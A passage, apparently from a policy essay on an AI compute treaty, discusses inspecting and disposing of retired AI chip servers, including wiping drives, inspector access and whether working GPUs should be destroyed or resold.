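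Operators may object more strongly to letting foreign inspectors near machines that have held model weights and customers' data. Retirement is the easiest time to meet this objection, because the owner can wipe the server and remove its drives before inspectors arrive. Shavit suggests moving servers to a neutral site after removing their storage, which would also keep inspectors out of the data centre. A data centre's location may be sensitive too, but Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A government that used AI chips for military work might still refuse inspection, and wiping the drives wouldn't hide how many chips it had.

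Destroying chips at the end of a five-year write-off is hard to justify, because most of them probably still work and universities or hospitals could use them for years. The draft treaty doesn't require it, since an owner could sell a working chip to another declared facility with 14 days' notice. The treaty's ban on salvage is probably too strict, because cases, power supplies and ordinary processors pose little risk. The technical body should give standing permission to reuse them. Without a treaty, there is even less reason to destroy working GPUs. An owner that has purged the drives, checked the buyer and kept the records gains little from destroying them, unless it doubts that the buyer will keep them where they are supposed to be.
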